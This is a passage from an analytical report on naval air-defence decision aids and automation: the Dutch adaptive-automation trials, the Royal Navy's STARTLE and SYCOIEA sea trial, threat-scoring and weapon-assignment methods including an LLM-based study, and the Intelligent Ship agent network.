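The aid also reduced talk. About a fifth of all messages clarified something already said. When the aid was available, fewer of these concerned an aircraft's speed, altitude or electronic emissions. Questions about whether a track had responded to a warning remained as common as before, because the tested version did not display that information. This pattern is good evidence that the officers were reading the panels and not just reacting to new equipment. Observers who checked once a minute found them looking at the aid 66 per cent of the time.

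The officers disliked one panel, which used coloured squares to show how closely a track matched a template of known threats, and the designers dropped it. Officers compare tracks with familiar patterns most of the time, so they may have preferred to do it themselves, or the squares may have been a poor display. The officers also asked to be able to override the aid's priorities and threat assessments.

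The researchers lacked the resources to test each panel separately, so the results apply only to the aid as a whole. The evidence is also weaker on mistaken shootings, the problem that prompted the programme. Officers rated the list of evidence highly for helping them avoid firing on friendly or neutral aircraft, but Morrison and colleagues do not report how often teams made that mistake with and without the aid.

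### Two assessments of every track

The Dutch researchers studied how an officer could hand decisions to the software and take them back, partly because navies were putting fewer people in the operations room. Their approach, adaptive automation, adjusts the division of work between person and machine as the person's workload changes. *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* (Arciszewski, de Greef and van Delft, 2009) describes a design in which the software continuously builds its own picture of the situation, whether or not an officer is working on the same tracks.

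de Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, explain how this works. The combat management system keeps two records for each track. One contains the type and identity that the officer has entered, and the other contains the results of the software's own reasoning from sensor data. Because the second record always exists, the software can offer advice at once or take over a task without first having to catch up. The design has four levels of automation, and their names do not quite match the usual delegation levels.

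| Dutch level | What the software does | Nearest delegation level |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Shows its assessment when the officer asks | Advise |
| Consent | Compares the two records and alerts the officer to significant differences | Advise |
| Veto | Acts on its own assessment and tells the officer, who can intervene | Act unless a human vetoes |
| System | Takes over the task entirely | Act automatically |

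At the Consent level, the software only points out a disagreement. It does not prepare an action and wait for approval, although the name suggests it would. The Veto level means different things for different tasks, because an officer can correct a wrong identity a few seconds after the software assigns it but often cannot call back a missile.

An officer uses what Arciszewski and colleagues call working agreements to set, in advance, the lowest and highest level at which the software may operate. Because the design divides the work by track, these limits can differ between tracks as well as between tasks. Most earlier schemes gave a whole task, such as identification, to either the person or the machine. With this design, an officer can let the software identify routine airliners while personally identifying everything else.

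Comparing the two records could catch some errors of the kind made aboard the Vincennes. But if the software's rules also labelled any closing aircraft that ignored warnings as suspect, the two records would agree and no alert would appear.

### What triggers a change

de Greef and Arciszewski distinguish two reasons for the software to do more. An officer may have overlooked one urgent track, or may have too much work overall.

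Distance usually determines when the software steps in for a single urgent track. A ship might require every track to be identified before it comes within a certain range, called the identification safety range. If a track reaches that range unidentified, the software steps in for that track alone. It could also step in when the crew has not engaged a hostile missile by a given distance, or when a target is about to come too close for a weapon to work. Because these rules are fixed, an officer can predict when they will apply.

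General overload is much harder to detect. The simplest method is to let officers ask for help, but an overloaded officer may well neglect to ask. Heart rate and similar signals change only after the load has risen, and they can also be elevated in someone who is coping well by trying harder. Laboratory studies often measure spare attention with an artificial second task, which nobody would add in a real operations room.

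In *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, the Dutch researchers de Greef and Arciszewski (2007) therefore proposed using the work itself, by timing how long an officer takes to respond when the software signals a difference between the two records. They tested the idea on recordings from an earlier trial of a new workstation with eight Dutch warfare officers. One officer took 32.9 seconds on average over three scenarios, with a standard error of 3 seconds, so the software would have taken on more authority when this officer's response time exceeded 35.9 seconds.

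The recordings also showed weaknesses in this measure. In one scenario the officer received 21 signals and took longer than the threshold on seven of them, although the researchers had used the same scenario to set the threshold. The standard error describes the precision of their estimated average, and single responses vary much more widely than that, so a threshold this close to the average will pick up many responses that are only a little slow. The signals also came at irregular intervals, with none for more than seven minutes in the middle of the scenario and five within seven seconds near the end. De Greef and Arciszewski concluded that response time was not enough by itself.

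They added measures of the workload the situation created. The software would count all tracks and, separately, the unknown, suspect and hostile ones, which take more thought than friendly or neutral ones. It would also count the differences between the two records, since a growing number suggests the officer is falling behind. It could project each track's course to estimate how many would enter the officer's area in the next few minutes, and so respond before the overload began.

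A test with 18 university students gave this some support. The students monitored, classified and identified every track within 38 nautical miles on a simplified workstation. The easiest scenario had 9 tracks, 1 of which behaved in a hostile way. The middle scenario had 19 tracks, 7 of them hostile, and the hardest had 34, 16 of them hostile. Every 100 seconds the students rated their workload from one to five, and the ratings rose significantly with each increase in difficulty. Because the researchers raised the total number of tracks and the number of hostile tracks together, the test cannot show how much each contributed. It also cannot show whether experienced officers would find the workload similar.

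### An airliner and an unknown aircraft

An invented case shows how the parts fit together. Before going on watch, an officer makes the following working agreement:

| Task | Track that matches an airliner | Fast unknown track |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Consent to System | Consent to Veto |
| Monitoring of behaviour | Consent to System | Consent only |
| Engagement | Advice only | Consent only |

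An hour later the ship has 34 tracks around it and the officer is responding slowly to signals. An airliner is 35 nautical miles away, inside its airway and sending a civil transponder code. Both the officer and the software have recorded it as neutral. A second aircraft has just appeared 30 nautical miles away, flying towards the ship at 600 knots and not answering the electronic challenge. The software has recorded it as suspect, but the officer has not yet looked at it.

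The software now has grounds to reduce the officer's general workload. It raises the identification and monitoring of the airliner to the System level, which gives it full authority over that aircraft's identity, and stops sending signals about it. The unknown aircraft stays at Consent, where the software has no authority over its identity, so the officer gets an alert that the software considers it suspect. This relieves the officer of routine work but not of the difficult judgement, in line with the researchers' principle that the software should first take the work that matters least to the officer's grasp of the situation.

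At 600 knots, the unknown aircraft covers 10 nautical miles in a minute. If the identification safety range is 20 nautical miles, the officer has one minute to identify it. An officer who needed 33 seconds to respond to the alert would use more than half of that minute. If the aircraft reaches 20 nautical miles unidentified, the software raises identification to the Veto level, labels the aircraft suspect and informs the officer. The software cannot fire, because the agreement keeps engagement at the Consent level however busy the officer becomes.

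The airliner is the less obvious danger. If it turns off its airway and descends, it no longer matches the first column, and under the agreement it returns to an officer who may not have been watching it for ten minutes. A hostile aircraft that imitated an airliner well would cause no alert. The officer could guard against this by limiting identification to Veto in the first column, but this would cause more interruptions during the busiest part of the watch.

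### The trial with Dutch officers

Four warfare officers and four assistants of the Royal Netherlands Navy tested the design at a workstation with four touch screens, connected to a simulated combat management system and ship. They had a day of instruction and practice before the trial. Each had to identify the contacts around the ship, defend it, steer it and direct a helicopter. Two scenarios involved conventional air and surface warfare, and two involved smuggling in civilian traffic, with the possibility of a terrorist attack. All four were meant to be demanding, and each lasted about 20 minutes.

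According to de Greef and Arciszewski, performance was clearly better when the division of work could change than when it could not, while the officers' ratings of workload and trust did not differ. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (de Greef, Arciszewski and Neerincx, 2010) reports an overall efficiency effect of 60 per cent in an evaluation with eight naval officers, and 65 per cent in the more complicated scenarios against irregular opponents, with no negative side effects. Judging by the number of officers and the types of scenario, both papers seem to describe the same trial, so they probably should not count as independent evidence. The efficiency figures also do not measure whether the extra identities were correct.

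In the runs without adaptive help, the officers rated their workload no higher in the smuggling scenarios than in the conventional ones, even though a larger share of the tracks was ambiguous and more were waiting for a first identity. The officers also took longer to respond and left more signals unanswered. De Greef and Arciszewski think the officers kept the load comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk from contacts farther out. One officer said his rating should have been at the maximum much of the time, because he had not finished the work.

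This may also explain why the adaptive mode improved performance without reducing officers' reported workload. People who always work at a comfortable pace will use any help to get more done. By contrast, *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of experiments on adaptive automation in industrial settings, found a reliable reduction in workload and a moderate gain in performance.

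### Taking over when the officer is busiest

A system that takes on more work when the officer is under stress does so when the officer has least time to check it. Arciszewski and colleagues answer that the software can take over only the responsibilities the officer has accepted in advance in a working agreement. The officer can draw up that agreement calmly, with time to think about which mistakes would be tolerable.

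A working agreement that sets in advance what the software may do is a good answer to the worry that software might take over officers' authority, but it only partly answers the worry about whether officers can check the software's work. Agreeing at noon that the software may identify airliners does not help an officer notice at three o'clock that it has misidentified one. An Aegis doctrine statement has the same weakness. A working agreement works best when it sets tight limits on irreversible actions, such as firing, but it also gives officers the least help with those actions.

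The smuggling scenarios are evidence against the alternative of letting officers decide when to delegate. Officers in those scenarios fell behind without reporting a heavier workload, so they might not have asked for help. The crew of the Stark likewise never put their Phalanx gun in automatic mode. Software that measures unfinished work can at least step in without relying on how busy the officer feels.

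The Dutch trial did not test the case that worries critics most, in which the software takes over a track and gets it wrong. De Greef and Arciszewski do not describe any run in which they deliberately introduced such an error. A trial of eight people in 20-minute scenarios would also be too small to reveal a rare failure, so the absence of side effects is only modestly reassuring.

Later work found that the handover itself adds to workload. *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) describes three experiments with 40 participants each at the US Naval Postgraduate School. The participants handled several tasks at once in a NASA computer simulation that did not involve air defence. Their workload remained higher for a time after a task switched between manual and automatic control. If the same holds in an operations room, a system that changes levels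 often could add to the load it is meant to relieve, and would do so at the busiest moment. Longer gaps between changes would reduce this effect but delay the help.

### Trust and the risk of over-reliance

The Dutch officers trusted the adaptive system about as much as the fixed one. This result is weaker than it may sound, because safety depends on whether officers trust the software more when it is right than when it is wrong. To measure that, researchers would have to vary how often the software is wrong and count how often officers follow it. They cannot detect automation bias from ratings of overall trust, because a biased officer may be entirely satisfied with the software.

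There is still little public evidence of this kind from naval air defence. The most recent TNO work is about how to design the handover, and it relies on expert opinion. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes two trial interfaces for supervising a group of uncrewed naval boats. In one, a person selected among tasks the software proposed, while in the other, a person set goals and the software chose and carried out the tasks. Two naval experts used both in a scenario that moved from low urgency to an acute threat, and neither interface was clearly better throughout.

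The team then combined the two in a mixed version. Its software gathers and interprets sensor data largely on its own and explains its interpretation, while the operator can still open the unfiltered data. It ranks possible actions, but the operator can overrule it. It carries out routine manoeuvres automatically but refers dangerous or escalatory actions to a person. Two further experts evaluated this version, and the evaluations favoured different levels of automation at different stages of a decision. The study used four experts in all and did not measure errors, so it can help designers choose what to test but cannot show that officers would use the mixed version safely.

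van Tuijn and colleagues themselves list two risks. Operators may misunderstand who is in control when the modes can change, and they may rely too heavily on the software's early interpretation and intervene too late. The TADMUS list of evidence and assumptions was an earlier attempt to limit this kind of over-reliance, by showing officers what an assessment rested on.

The 2026 design also shows that a mode's name can mislead about how much control it leaves the operator. The design specifies "human-approved execution" for dangerous or escalatory actions, but the software may proceed either after explicit approval or when a visible countdown runs out. A busy operator could let the action go ahead without considering it. The team proposes letting commanders lock critical tasks in this mode before a mission, which would prevent a switch to fully automatic execution. Unless they also removed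 the countdown, the software could still act without anyone's approval.

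## The British sea trial of threat ranking and weapon advice

The American and Dutch researchers tested their decision aids in simulators ashore. In May 2021 the Royal Navy ran two newer ones aboard warships at sea during a missile-defence exercise. STARTLE alerts operators to suspicious contacts, and SYCOIEA ranks threats and recommends what to use against them. Together they cover threat evaluation and weapon assignment, the steps that lead directly to an order to fire.

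### Two programs on two ships

The exercise, Formidable Shield, ran from 15 May to 3 June at the Ministry of Defence's Hebrides range off north-west Scotland, according to Scott's Janes article, *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of ‘ASD/FS-21'*. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* reports that the exercise involved ten nations, more than 15 ships, 10 aircraft and about 3,300 people. The destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster carried both programs. A second frigate, HMS Argyll, worked instead on upgraded software and new tactics for its radar and missiles.

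The Royal Navy's *Navy tests artificial intelligence against supersonic missiles* (2021) describes targets that ranged from ballistic missiles to missiles flying just above the waves at twice the speed of sound. At that speed, about 680 metres per second at sea level, a missile would take about 41 seconds to cover the 28 km from the radar horizon in the earlier example.

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the ministry's research agency, led the experiment. The British technology company Roke developed STARTLE, and the IT company CGI developed SYCOIEA. Both programs ran on shared computing infrastructure from BAE Systems, alongside the ships' existing combat management systems.

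STARTLE was several years old by then. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE) reported that Dstl had given Roke a £1 million contract to develop it and test it in a demonstrator combat system. OODA Loop's *Royal Navy to explore artificial intelligence use in battle threat assessment* (2016) also reported the contract that October. The design imitates conditioned fear in mammals, in which an animal reacts to a learned sign of danger before examining it closely. Roke's product page, *What is STARTLE®?*, describes a threat detector that provides the quick reaction and triggers an analyser to investigate further. The program can also direct a sensor to collect more data without waiting for an operator. Roke says that STARTLE includes machine learning, which makes it quick to adapt, and that an operator can check its reasoning.

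Aboard the ships, STARTLE continuously monitored all contacts and alerted operators to anomalous or suspicious behaviour, according to Dstl's *The Science Inside 2021* (2021). Unusual behaviour is not always dangerous, and dangerous contacts are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. If one track in 1,000 is hostile, and a detector catches it but also flags 2 per cent of the rest, the operator gets about 21 alerts, of which 20 are false.

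SYCOIEA does more of the officer's work. According to Dstl, it assesses a track's identity, its classification and how certain its hostile intent is, then recommends a sequence of "effects" (missiles, gunfire, jamming and other countermeasures) against several threats at once. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023), a Dstl summary for potential suppliers, says SYCOIEA uses "AI techniques" for the assessment, a phrase that could cover fixed rules and optimisation as well as machine learning.

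Cooke and Tate add that the operator can accept or veto a recommended course of action, depending on the automation mode. If the operator did nothing, the software would normally go ahead only under a veto arrangement. The Royal Navy and the UK Government describe only recommendations and advice at Formidable Shield. They do not state which mode the crews used or whether either ship fired on SYCOIEA's advice.

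### Claims and missing measurements

The Royal Navy claimed that SYCOIEA let operations room teams identify incoming missiles and choose a weapon "more quickly than even the most experienced operator". Leading Seaman Sean Brooks, who worked in Lancaster's operations room, said he had identified missile threats faster than usual and could "even outwit the operations room". The ship's weapon engineer officer, Lieutenant Commander Adam Leveridge, called the performance against a live supersonic missile "truly impressive". He also said that, despite earlier experiments with AI, this was its first test against live missiles.

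Neither the Royal Navy nor the UK Government published a measurement to support these claims. They gave no times with and without the programs, which a claim about speed requires. They also did not publish how many missiles the trial involved, how many false alerts STARTLE raised or how often officers rejected SYCOIEA's advice. Dstl's programme manager, Alasdair Gilchrist, said his team could prove in the laboratory that the AI worked, but the release contains no laboratory figures. The test of the TADMUS display in the 1990s produced much better public evidence, even though it took place ashore.

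Some of this may be classified, and some may not exist. Scott describes the exercise as a chance to evaluate the programs' performance and gather live data for refining them. Jayne Adamson, a Dstl adviser quoted by Security on Screen, also expected scientists to use the data to improve threat evaluation and weapon assignment in future systems. The exercise could achieve these aims without showing that the programs help.

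A few live missiles could not have proved the software reliable anyway. If a program makes no mistakes against ten targets, its true error rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A missile range is also a poor place to test whether software can tell a missile from an airliner, because the organisers keep civil aircraft away and the crews know that an attack is coming. A live trial is a good test of whether software copes with real radar data, sea clutter and the ship's own network, which simulators often get wrong.

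### What became of them

SYCOIEA was still a "research demonstrator" in April 2023, when Cooke and Tate described it. Its developers had built it for air defence and had recently extended it to surface ships and submarines. Dstl had used it ashore alongside other software agents in its Intelligent Ship experiments. STARTLE is on sale. On an undated page, Roke cites successful sea trials in support of the Royal Navy and use by teams that protect large computer networks, but does not claim that any navy has the program in service.

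Meanwhile the Navy has kept paying for its existing systems. The UK Government's *Threat detection systems on Royal Navy warships upgraded* (2025) announced the RECODE contract in January 2025. Under it, BAE Systems will maintain and modernise the combat management systems of British frigates, destroyers and aircraft carriers for £285 million, according to DE&S, the ministry's procurement organisation. DE&S lists threat evaluation among the tools these systems already provide, so finding that function on a British warship is not evidence that SYCOIEA is aboard.

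Officials still seemed to regard newer methods as immature in 2025. A UK Government case study on MEWP, a naval project with an open software architecture, lists novel algorithms for threat evaluation and weapon assignment as examples of technology at a low readiness level. Defence Online (2025) printed the same text that May. UK Defence Journal's *Royal Navy outlines AI drive to speed targeting cycle* reports that the defence minister Luke Pollard said in a parliamentary answer that several Royal Navy initiatives were using AI to speed up decisions. This suggests continuing interest, but it is unclear whether either program, or anything derived from them, has entered service.

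### How software scores a threat

The UK Government describes SYCOIEA as identifying "the nearest threat". Taken literally, that would be a poor way to rank threats, because a slow aircraft nearby may matter less than a fast missile farther away. Most methods start from what a track could do and how soon it could do it.

Two useful quantities follow from simple geometry. Suppose a track is at distance R from the ship and flies at speed v, on a course that differs by an angle θ from the straight line to the ship. If the ship's own movement is small enough to ignore, the track will pass at a distance of

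d = R sin θ,

which is its closest approach, and will get there after a time of

t = R cos θ / v.

The following three tracks are invented:

| | Fast, low contact | Airliner | Helicopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance now | 25 km | 25 km | 8 km |
| Speed | 680 m/s | 230 m/s | 60 m/s |
| Angle off the line to the ship | 2° | 20° | 5° |
| Closest approach | 0.9 km | 8.6 km | 0.7 km |
| Time to closest approach | 37 s | 102 s | 133 s |

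The helicopter is the nearest and will pass closest, but the fast contact will arrive more than a minute and a half before it.

A rule-based program turns such numbers into a score. An engineer might award three points to a track that will arrive within 60 seconds, two if it will pass within 2 km and two if it is faster than 300 metres per second. The fast contact then scores seven, the helicopter two and the airliner zero. Officers can read these rules and argue about them. But a track due in 61 seconds scores three points fewer than one due in 59, although the danger is practically the same. An attacker can also exploit the rules. A missile that flies 20 degrees off the direct line doesn't score the two points for closest approach until it turns in at the end.

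A learned model replaces the engineer's points with weights that it calculates from past examples. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, the software adds up the weighted features to get a number z and converts it into a probability:

P(hostile) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose training produced z = −2 + 0.01v − 0.02t − 0.3d, with v in metres per second, t in seconds and d in kilometres. These weights are invented too. The fast contact gets a probability of 98 per cent, and the airliner and the helicopter get about 1 per cent each. The probability changes smoothly with each input, without a sudden jump at a threshold, and the engineer did not have to guess how much a kilometre should count against a second.

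The same weights give only 30 per cent to a subsonic anti-ship missile flying at 306 metres per second, at the same distance and on the same course as the fast contact. A model could learn such weights if most of the attacks in its training data were supersonic, since it would then rely mainly on high speed to identify an attack. An engineer can find this fault by reading four numbers. In a neural network that takes in the whole history of a track, a similar fault could lie in thousands or millions of values, and engineers would have to find it by testing.

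The training examples also need labels, so somebody must have decided which tracks were hostile. Simulated attacks come with labels, but they reflect the engineer's idea of how an enemy attacks. If the labels come from officers' judgements at sea, the model also learns the officers' mistakes. Aboard the Vincennes, an operator labelled Flight 655 "unknown, assumed enemy" as soon as it crossed the coast. A model trained on many such labels would tend to repeat that assumption, and officers might take the matching output as confirmation.

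### The weapon assignment problem

Once the software has ranked the threats, it still has to divide a limited number of weapons among them. The mathematician's version of this task dates from the 1950s. In its standard form, the aim is to minimise the total damage to be expected from threats that get through:

minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

The symbols mean the following:

- i numbers the threats, and j numbers the types of weapon.
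- Vᵢ is the value of threat i, or how much damage it would do if nothing stopped it.
- pᵢⱼ is the kill probability, the chance that one weapon of type j destroys threat i.
- xᵢⱼ is the number of weapons of type j that the ship fires at threat i. It must be a whole number, and the total for each type cannot exceed what the ship has available.
- Σᵢ means adding up over all threats, and Πⱼ means multiplying over all types of weapon.

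The term (1 − pᵢⱼ) is the chance that a single shot misses. Raising it to the power xᵢⱼ gives the chance that all the shots of that type miss, provided that the shots are independent, which they may not be. If the first interceptor misses because the radar's estimate of the missile's height is wrong, the second will probably miss for the same reason.

Take two threats with values of 10 and 6, and a ship with three interceptors that each have a kill probability of 0.7. Each shot therefore misses 3 times in 10. The possible ways of using all three are:

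| Interceptors at first threat | Interceptors at second threat | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 × 0.027 + 6 = 6.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.70 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.09 = 3.54 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 + 6 × 0.027 = 10.16 |

The best choice is two against the first threat and one against the second. This leaves the second threat a 30 per cent chance of getting through, and the sailors on the ship it is aimed at might disagree with that choice.

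The formula above also assumes that the ship fires everything at once. If there is time to see the results of the first shots, the ship can fire one interceptor at each threat and keep the third for whichever threat survives. If both survive, it fires at the first threat. The expected damage then falls by about a third, to 1.82. This benefit disappears if the officer takes too long over the first shots.

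### Who sets the values

If the second threat has a value of 12 instead of 6, firing two interceptors at the first threat and one at the second leaves expected damage of 4.50. Firing one at the first and two at the second leaves 4.08, so it becomes the better choice. With equal kill probabilities, the spare interceptor always goes to the threat with the higher value. The recommendation therefore changes once the second threat's value passes the first's value of 10, even if nothing about either missile has changed. Whoever sets the values, perhaps months earlier in an office ashore, makes much of the decision.

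Those values contain judgements that have little to do with mathematics. A missile heading for an aircraft carrier presumably deserves a higher value than one heading for a frigate, but somebody has to decide how much higher, and whether the value should reflect the cost of the ship, the number of people aboard or the importance of the mission. An officer may be using a program that assumes one crew matters twice as much as another, even if the officer would hesitate to say so.

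The kill probabilities also matter, sometimes in unexpected ways. If the threats keep their original values of 10 and 6 but the interceptors are better against the first, with a kill probability of 0.9, one shot is nearly enough for that threat and the spare interceptor does more good against the second. If the 0.9 is a manufacturer's optimistic estimate, the program will underprotect the more valuable ship.

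A more serious problem arises when a track might be harmless. One way to set Vᵢ is to multiply the damage a threat could do by the probability that it is hostile. An aircraft that could do 10 units of damage, but has only a 5 per cent chance of being hostile, then gets a value of 0.5. If this aircraft is added to the original two threats, the best assignment uses no interceptors against it when six or fewer are available. With seven, the best assignment uses the seventh against the aircraft, because another shot at either missile would reduce the expected damage by less. The formula does not account for the harm of killing the people aboard an aircraft that is 95 per cent likely to be harmless.

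Engineers can prevent this by adding such a penalty or by excluding every track that does not meet the rules of engagement. Exclusion is probably safer, because nobody has to decide how large the penalty for hitting an airliner should be, and an officer can check the rule easily. It also separates identifying a track from choosing a weapon. But exclusion still relies on correct identification, so it would fail after a misidentification like the one aboard the Vincennes.

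### Exact search, reinforcement learning and a language model

When all the interceptors are alike, a computer can find the best assignment by giving each one in turn to the threat where it removes the most expected damage. With several types of weapon, this method can miss the best assignment, and the number of combinations to check grows quickly as interceptors and threats are added. A computer can check all 65,536 combinations of eight interceptors and four threats in a fraction of a second, but twenty of each allow about 10²⁶. The problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast for every large case.

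*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) compares several ways around this. Most of them simplify the aim by scoring each pairing of interceptor and target separately and adding up the scores. The Hungarian algorithm, from 1955, finds the best one-to-one matching under that simplification. Mixed-integer programming can also enforce limits such as a launcher's capacity or a weapon's range, but takes much longer as the problem grows. In an auction method, the interceptors bid for targets and exchange bids with their neighbours, which suits a group with poor communications but does not guarantee the best result.

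In the formula with kill probabilities, a second shot at the same missile is worth less than the first, because the first may already have destroyed it. Adding up a fixed value for each pairing of weapon and missile ignores this, so even a guaranteed optimum for the simplified problem can be a mediocre answer to the real one.

A reinforcement learning program instead plays out many simulated attacks, receives a penalty for each threat that gets through, and gradually learns which actions reduce the penalties. Its most plausible advantage is in attacks that unfold over time, where it must decide whether to fire now or save interceptors for a second wave. An exact method has to work backwards through all the possible outcomes, which soon become too many to compute, whereas a trained program has done most of the calculation beforehand and can answer almost at once.

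The penalties, however, are equivalent to the values Vᵢ, so someone still has to set them when reinforcement learning is used. The program also learns the simulator's kill probabilities and the simulated enemy's habits. If real interceptors miss more often than simulated ones, a program that has learned to fire one and wait may wait too long. Autenrieb and Ostermann think the method is promising against attacks that change, but that its need for large amounts of training data and its limited interpretability restrict its use where safety is critical.

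Their own proposal uses a language model. Their program periodically puts the distances, closing speeds, threat levels, priorities and previous assignment into a prompt for gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model must return a list that gives each interceptor one target. Conventional code checks that the list has the right form. If not, the code queries the model again, and after repeated failures it uses the Hungarian algorithm or mixed-integer programming instead.

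Autenrieb and Ostermann tested a language model in a two-dimensional simulation with ten interceptors, ten incoming targets and three places to defend. The interceptors destroyed all ten targets within 290 seconds, before any reached a protected zone. Each query took one to two seconds. Conventional methods achieved "similar or comparable" results in the same scenario, so the test showed that the language model could do the job but not that it outperformed them.

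The scenario was also easy. The targets did not manoeuvre, and the interceptors were already in the air when the simulation began. Priorities matter most when some targets must be left alone, but the model had ten interceptors for ten targets. Autenrieb and Ostermann leave thorough comparison with optimisation methods and other language models to future work. A newer model might give better assignments, but the Hungarian algorithm already solves a ten-by-ten matching exactly in well under a millisecond.

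They argue that their method needs no predefined weights and is easier to interpret. The first claim is true only in a narrow sense. The sample prompt includes a priority for each defended place (0.9, 0.6 and 0.4) and an instruction to favour the high ones, so a person has still set those values. Nobody has set how the model trades a high priority against a short distance, and nobody can look that up, whereas an engineer can read the weights in the conventional cost function.

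The claim about interpretation looks even weaker. Autenrieb and Ostermann's sample reply includes the explanation that interceptors 4 and 8 have new targets, but its ten numbers are identical to the previous assignment in the sample prompt. They offer this only as an illustration of a possible reply, so it does not show how often the model made such errors. But an officer with only a few seconds would probably read the explanation and not compare the numbers.

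The evidence favours ordinary optimisation for a single ship facing a handful of missiles. The calculation is fast, engineers can prove that it is correct for the values they gave it, and an officer can check what would change the answer. Machine learning has more to offer in threat evaluation, where nobody can write a complete rule for recognising an attack.

### When advice becomes the decision

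In the earlier example, the missile appears 28 km away at 680 metres per second. Assuming the software needs eight seconds to form a track and make a recommendation, the ship's interceptors average 850 metres per second, and the last interception must happen at least 5 km from the ship, the officer has about 20 seconds to respond if the ship will fire only one salvo. To leave time for a second salvo, with three seconds to see whether the first one worked, the officer has to respond in about four seconds.

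An experienced officer with 20 seconds can check the track's speed and height and perhaps ask a colleague, but four seconds is only enough to read a line of text and press a button. The specialists whom Calfee and Rowe interviewed allowed even an aggressive watchstander up to 10 seconds. An officer who stops to assess the recommendation gives up the second salvo. When a person cannot realistically reach a different answer before the deadline, the recommendation is in effect a decision by the software and the people who chose its values.

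That may be acceptable for a contact this fast and low, which is almost certainly a missile. Choosing between two suitable interceptors is mostly a technical matter. A crew working it out by hand would probably do worse, and they would lose their ship if they got it wrong.

The danger is greater when one recommendation also contains the judgement that the track is hostile. According to Dstl, SYCOIEA assesses identity and hostile intent before it recommends a response, so an officer who accepts its choice of weapon may also be accepting its identification of the track. The Royal Navy describes SYCOIEA as building upon STARTLE, so a false alarm from one program could also affect the other, and agreement between them would not be an independent second opinion. When the track is a slow aircraft at medium height, the crew may have several minutes to check the advice, but a crew that has practised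 accepting advice within four seconds might still accept it that quickly.

Designers can leave the officer more of the decision without slowing it down. They could require a separate confirmation of identity as soon as the track appears, before the software recommends any weapon. The display could also show how close the choice was. In the example with values of 10 and 6, it might show that the second-best assignment leaves expected damage of 3.54 instead of 2.70, and that the order reverses if the second threat is valued above 10. An officer who has just heard that the second missile is heading for a hospital ship can use that information in a couple of seconds. The captain should see and approve the values before the watch begins, since there will be no time to discuss them during an attack.

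The Navy could test ashore whether officers would use such a display well by inserting wrong recommendations into SYCOIEA's advice and varying how long officers have to respond. If officers given four seconds accepted wrong recommendations about as often as right ones, requiring their approval would delay the response without guarding against errors.

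## The Intelligent Ship experiments

SYCOIEA can recommend a weapon against an incoming missile, but the ship's course may block the shot, or the ship may lack the electrical power to run the weapon. Officers on the bridge, in the operations room and in the machinery control room resolve these conflicts by talking to each other. In the Intelligent Ship project, Dstl connected SYCOIEA to programs for navigation, engineering, damage control and planning, and experienced officers ran the combined system in a simulator ashore. Each officer supervised software that also took information, and sometimes instructions, from other software.

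Dstl wanted ideas for the 2040s and later, according to *The UK's Intelligent Ship Project* (Cox, 2021). The first call for proposals, a 2019 *Competition document*, offered £1 million, and by November 2020 suppliers had built prototype programs and a network to join them. The ministry awarded another £3 million for phase 2, according to Shephard's *DASA doles out funding for Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (2021). In that phase, which ended in March 2022, the suppliers connected the programs and tested them with officers. Phase 3 concentrated on air defence and included a redesign of the human team. None of the phases aimed to reduce crews, although Dstl's staff expected smaller crews to become possible if the technology matured.

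### The agents and their network

The project called each program an agent. Cooke and Tate describe the agents in the phase 2 system, of which these were the main ones:

| Agent | Work | Learned component |
|---|---|---|
| KNOT | Turns written naval orders into data that other agents can search, and back again | Language model trained for naval orders |
| GALILEO | Breaks a mission into tasks and allocates them to agents | None named |
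| AFPO | Tests plans, and raises an alert when events depart from the chosen one | Neural network that predicts where other craft will go |
| TACNAV | Navigates within the international collision rules | None named |
| ACE | Runs the engines and electrical power | None named |
| IBIS | Sets priorities for firefighting and repair | Reinforcement learning |
| Red Mirror | Predicts the enemy's next move | None named |
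| SYCOIEA | Ranks threats and recommends weapons | "AI techniques" |
| CIAO | Ranks other agents' conflicting recommendations | Reinforcement learning |

CGI built the network, ISAIN. An agent that needs information sends a request to ISAIN, which passes it to whichever agent can answer. Engineers can therefore replace one agent without rewriting the others. They can also make ISAIN hold an agent's output until a person approves it. Making the agents' data compatible was harder, because they did not all express time, heading and position in the same way. An error caused by such a mismatch can spread through the network to several agents before anyone sees it.

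According to Mansor's *Human-machine teaming for Artificial Chief Engineer*, Rolls-Royce designed the engineering agent, ACE, for ships with few or no people aboard, then gave it three modes of delegation for this project. In Approval Required mode, ACE waits for consent before acting. In Veto Option Available mode, it acts after a set period unless vetoed. In Information Only mode, it changes the machinery at once and tells the officer what it has done. Despite its name, Information Only gives ACE the most authority, and it was the only mode that ran in the networked evaluations.

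Rolls-Royce also tried ACE with officers outside the network. In the automatic mode they found its decisions mostly logical and its screen clear. But when they had to approve or veto decisions, the same screen showed too little information, and they could not interpret it quickly. The company had added the buttons but barely changed the rest of the display. Mansor suggests that people may examine a decision more closely when they have the final authority over it. She had too few users for a statistical test, but the finding is plausible. It matters for any navy that plans to keep control by adding an approval step, because an officer needs more information to approve an action than to watch one.

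### Five runs in a simulated strait

The final evaluation of phase 2 took place in Dstl's Command Lab near Portsmouth. The operators, Royal Navy officers posted to Dstl as advisers, played the commanding officer, the air-warfare officer, the principal warfare officer, the officer of the watch and the marine engineering officer. Each used one to three agents.

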